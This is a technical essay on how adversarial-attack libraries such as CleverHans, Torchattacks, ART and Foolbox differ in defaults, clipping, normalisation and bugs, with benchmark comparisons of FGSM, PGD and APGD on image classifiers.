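Mistakes about pixel scale are easy to make. If a user passes ε = 8 to a library that expects pixels between 0 and 1, clipping turns almost every pixel fully black or white. If the user passes 0.031 to a model that takes pixels from 0 to 255, the perturbation disappears when the image is saved.

Normalisation is a subtler problem. For many PyTorch ImageNet models, the red channel must be normalised by subtracting 0.485 and dividing by 0.229. If the wrapped model includes this step, the attack works on ordinary pixels and ε limits the pixel change as intended. If the user normalises first and then runs the attack, a nominal budget of 8 levels changes the red channel by only 8 × 0.229 = 1.8 levels, and the model looks more robust than it is.

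Clipping, by contrast, can make an attack look stronger than it is. Torchattacks expects inputs between 0 and 1, but the red channel of a normalised image runs from about −2.1 to 2.2. Clipping the normalised values to between 0 and 1 would replace every original red value below 0.485 with 0.485 and every one above 0.714 with 0.714. The network might then fail simply because the image is washed out.

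CleverHans 2.1.0 doesn't clip adversarial images to the pixel range unless the user sets both limits. With its default ε of 0.3, FGSM can give a black MNIST pixel a value of −0.3, which no image file can store but the network can still process. An attack without clipping may therefore look stronger than any attack limited to valid pixel values.

To avoid label leaking, CleverHans uses the model's own prediction as the label unless the user supplies one, whereas Torchattacks requires the user to supply labels. The difference matters for images that the model already misclassifies, because an attack that uses the predicted label moves the image away from the wrong class and may accidentally make the model classify it correctly. If a model misclassifies 220 of 1,000 clean images and the attack corrects 30 of those errors, accuracy under attack is three percentage points higher than if those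 images had stayed misclassified.

An iterative attack also has to use the same label at every step. If the code took a new prediction as the label each time, then once the model was fooled, later steps would move the image away from the wrong class, possibly back towards the right one. CleverHans avoids this by predicting the label once, on the clean image.

Default step sizes also differ from those in the original papers. For MI-FGSM, Dong and colleagues set α to ε/T, which would be 0.03 for ten steps and ε = 0.3, while CleverHans uses 0.06. A pixel that moves down for two steps and up for eight ends 0.18 above its original value with the paper's step size, but would end 0.36 above it with CleverHans' step size, so the code clips the change to 0.3. Attacks with the same name can therefore produce perturbations of different sizes, which affects how visible they are and probably how well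 they transfer.

Libraries sometimes use different norms for their defaults. CleverHans and MindSpore's MindArmour both have a class called FastGradientMethod, but CleverHans defaults to an L∞ budget of 0.3 and MindArmour to an L2 budget of 0.07. Over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, an L2 length of 0.07 is a root-mean-square change of 0.0025, or 0.6 levels out of 255. The CleverHans default changes a typical pixel by about 76 levels, or 120 times as much.

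PyTorch's standard cross-entropy function averages the loss over the batch, which divides each image's gradient by the number of images. This doesn't affect a sign step unless a gradient entry becomes so small that it rounds to zero. But if an attack adds the raw gradient times a constant, switching from single images to batches of 128 makes every step 128 times shorter. CleverHans' momentum attack keeps each image's loss separate.

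Papernot and colleagues also warn that a perturbation can be too small for an 8-bit image to store. Rounding does not alter an FGSM perturbation with a budget of 8 levels, because every change is a whole number of levels. MI-FGSM with ten steps of 1.6 levels usually produces fractional values. If a pixel starts at 100 and moves up by 1.6, rounding gives 102, but a program that drops the fraction gives 101. If the pixel moves down by 1.6 instead, to 98.4, both give 98. Dropping fractions therefore shrinks upward changes and enlarges downward ones. An experimenter should save and reload the image before measuring the perturbation and the model's prediction.

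### The missing sign in the CleverHans report

Papernot and colleagues print the fast gradient sign method as

x* ← x + ε·∇ₓ J(f, θ, x)

where J is the loss, f the model and θ its weights. The sign function is missing, and so is the label that the loss needs. The equation is the same in the 2018 report for version 2.1.0.

A reader who followed it would take a step along the raw gradient. This is the same direction as FGV, but without the line search that sets FGV's step length. The parameter ε would no longer limit the change to any pixel. With ε = 0.3, a gradient entry of 0.001 changes its pixel by 0.0003, which rounding removes, while an entry of 10 changes it by 3, three times the brightness range.

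In practice the step would usually be far too small. In the earlier logistic regression example, with ‖w‖₁ = 20, yz = 2 and ε = 0.25, FGSM lowered yz by 5 and cut the model's confidence from 88% to 5%. Now suppose that the model has 784 weights of equal size. The gradient is the weight vector times the probability of the wrong class, 0.119, apart from the sign. The printed equation therefore lowers yz by

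0.25 × 0.119 × 20²/784 = 0.015

and the confidence falls from 88.1% to 87.9%. The attack would be weaker still on images that the model classifies more confidently, because their gradients are smaller. Someone testing a network this way would probably conclude that it was very robust, which is exactly the kind of false result that the library was supposed to prevent.

The code doesn't seem to have this problem. In CleverHans 2.1.0, the one-step attack uses the L∞ norm by default, a setting its documentation identifies as the fast gradient sign method. The momentum attack in the same file takes the sign of its running sum under that norm, so a single step of size ε reproduces FGSM. The best evidence is that in later tests by Cinà and colleagues, the CleverHans FGSM scored exactly the same as the versions in four other libraries on all five CIFAR-10 networks. An unsigned step would almost certainly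 have scored differently.

### Measured differences between libraries

Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations from six libraries and from the attacks' original authors, using default settings. Their main measure, optimality, compares an attack's accuracy-versus-budget curve with the curve for the best result any attack found on each image. An attack that always matches the best result scores 100%, and one that never succeeds should score 0%. For fixed-budget attacks such as FGSM, they searched for the smallest successful ε.

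The table gives averages over the five CIFAR-10 networks. AdvLib, by Rony and Ben Ayed, and DeepRobust are both PyTorch libraries. A dash means the benchmark gives no result.

| Library | FGSM, L∞ | FGM, L2 | I-FGSM, L2 | PGD, L∞ | PGD, L2 | APGD, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | – | – | – | 93.2% | 54.7% | 96.2% |
| Foolbox | 62.9% | 38.2% | 88.3% | 91.2% | 79.7% | – |
| Torchattacks | 62.9% | – | – | 89.4% | 83.0% | 61.3% |
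| ART | 62.9% | 38.0% | 22.6% | 88.2% | 82.4% | 77.5% |
| CleverHans | 62.9% | 37.9% | – | – | – | – |
| DeepRobust | 62.9% | 38.1% | – | 89.1% | 58.7% | – |

One-step attacks are highly repeatable. FGSM's scores are identical in all five libraries that have it, and the scores for its L2 form differ by less than half a point. With more than one step, results differ much more between libraries. On one adversarially trained network, the L2 form of I-FGSM scored 95% in Foolbox and 0.7% in ART. ART's iterative attack also scored lower than ART's one-step attack on four of the five networks. Cinà and colleagues don't explain ART's low scores, but they look much more like the result of a fault in the code or its settings than a weakness of the method.

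No library is best in every setting. AdvLib has the highest average for PGD under L∞ but the lowest under L2. Even under L∞ alone, ART's PGD is the worst of the five on the undefended network and the best on two of the defended networks.

Cinà and colleagues found some of the reasons APGD's results differ between libraries. ART restarts the attack from five random points by default, while AdvLib and the original code use one. The extra restarts use up the limit of 2,000 passes before the search reaches small values of ε. The problem comes partly from the benchmark's rules, so a user with a fixed ε and no limit on computation might get good results from the same code.

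In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues say that APGD's optimality falls from 90.9% in AdvLib to 26% in ART. Both figures are L1 scores. The detailed results suggest that the 90.9% belongs to the original authors' code. AdvLib's average over the five networks is about 81%, which is still far above ART's score.

The choice of loss may matter just as much. On ImageNet networks under L∞, AdvLib's APGD scored 97% and the original code scored 39.1%. AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio loss by default, while the original code used cross-entropy. If a paper names only APGD, readers can't tell which loss it used.

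The success rate of Torchattacks' APGD depended on the batch size. When it attacked images in batches, it made one forward pass and computed no gradients. Its 5.2% success rate on the undefended network probably came only from images that the network already got wrong. When the benchmark gave it one image at a time, it tied for the best L∞ score, at about 98.5%.

That failure also casts some doubt on the metric. An attack that never computes a gradient should score close to 0%, but the published L∞ scores for these runs are between 56% and 66%. FGSM's average of 62.9% is in the same range, although FGSM fooled the networks on nearly all the images. Readers therefore need the success rates and pass counts to interpret the middling scores.

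Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found a bug that affects ordinary PGD runs. The versions in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks all returned the last image on the attack's path, even if an earlier one had fooled the model and the last one didn't. The test would then count that image as robust. Wrapping the attack in a function that keeps the best image so far fixes this. AttackBench does this for every attack, so its scores may be better than those a user would get from the same libraries.

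The best image for a white-box test isn't necessarily the best one to transfer. Pintor and colleagues point out that AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails on the source model, which spoils a transfer test because the target model receives an unaltered image. Stopping at the first success could also hurt transfer, since Szegedy and colleagues' examples transferred much better after they enlarged the perturbations. A library should let the user choose among the last image, the first success and the image with the highest loss, and a paper should report the choice.

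Other bugs have more obvious effects. Torchattacks' version of DeepFool could crash on a batch because it handled labels incorrectly. Foolbox (2022) added an attack called AdamPGD in version 3.3.2, but a bug stopped it from using the Adam optimiser until the next release. Comparisons of PGD with AdamPGD in version 3.3.2 therefore did not test Adam. According to the AdverTorch documentation, the library's developers guard against such errors by checking some of their attacks against specific versions of Foolbox and CleverHans. These checks catch differences between libraries, but not mistakes that the libraries share, such as returning the last image.

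AttackBench doesn't include MI-FGSM, so its results can't show how much it matters that the momentum method's defaults differ between libraries. A useful test would run each library's version on the same source network, first with its own defaults and then with identical settings, and compare transfer rates and perturbation sizes.
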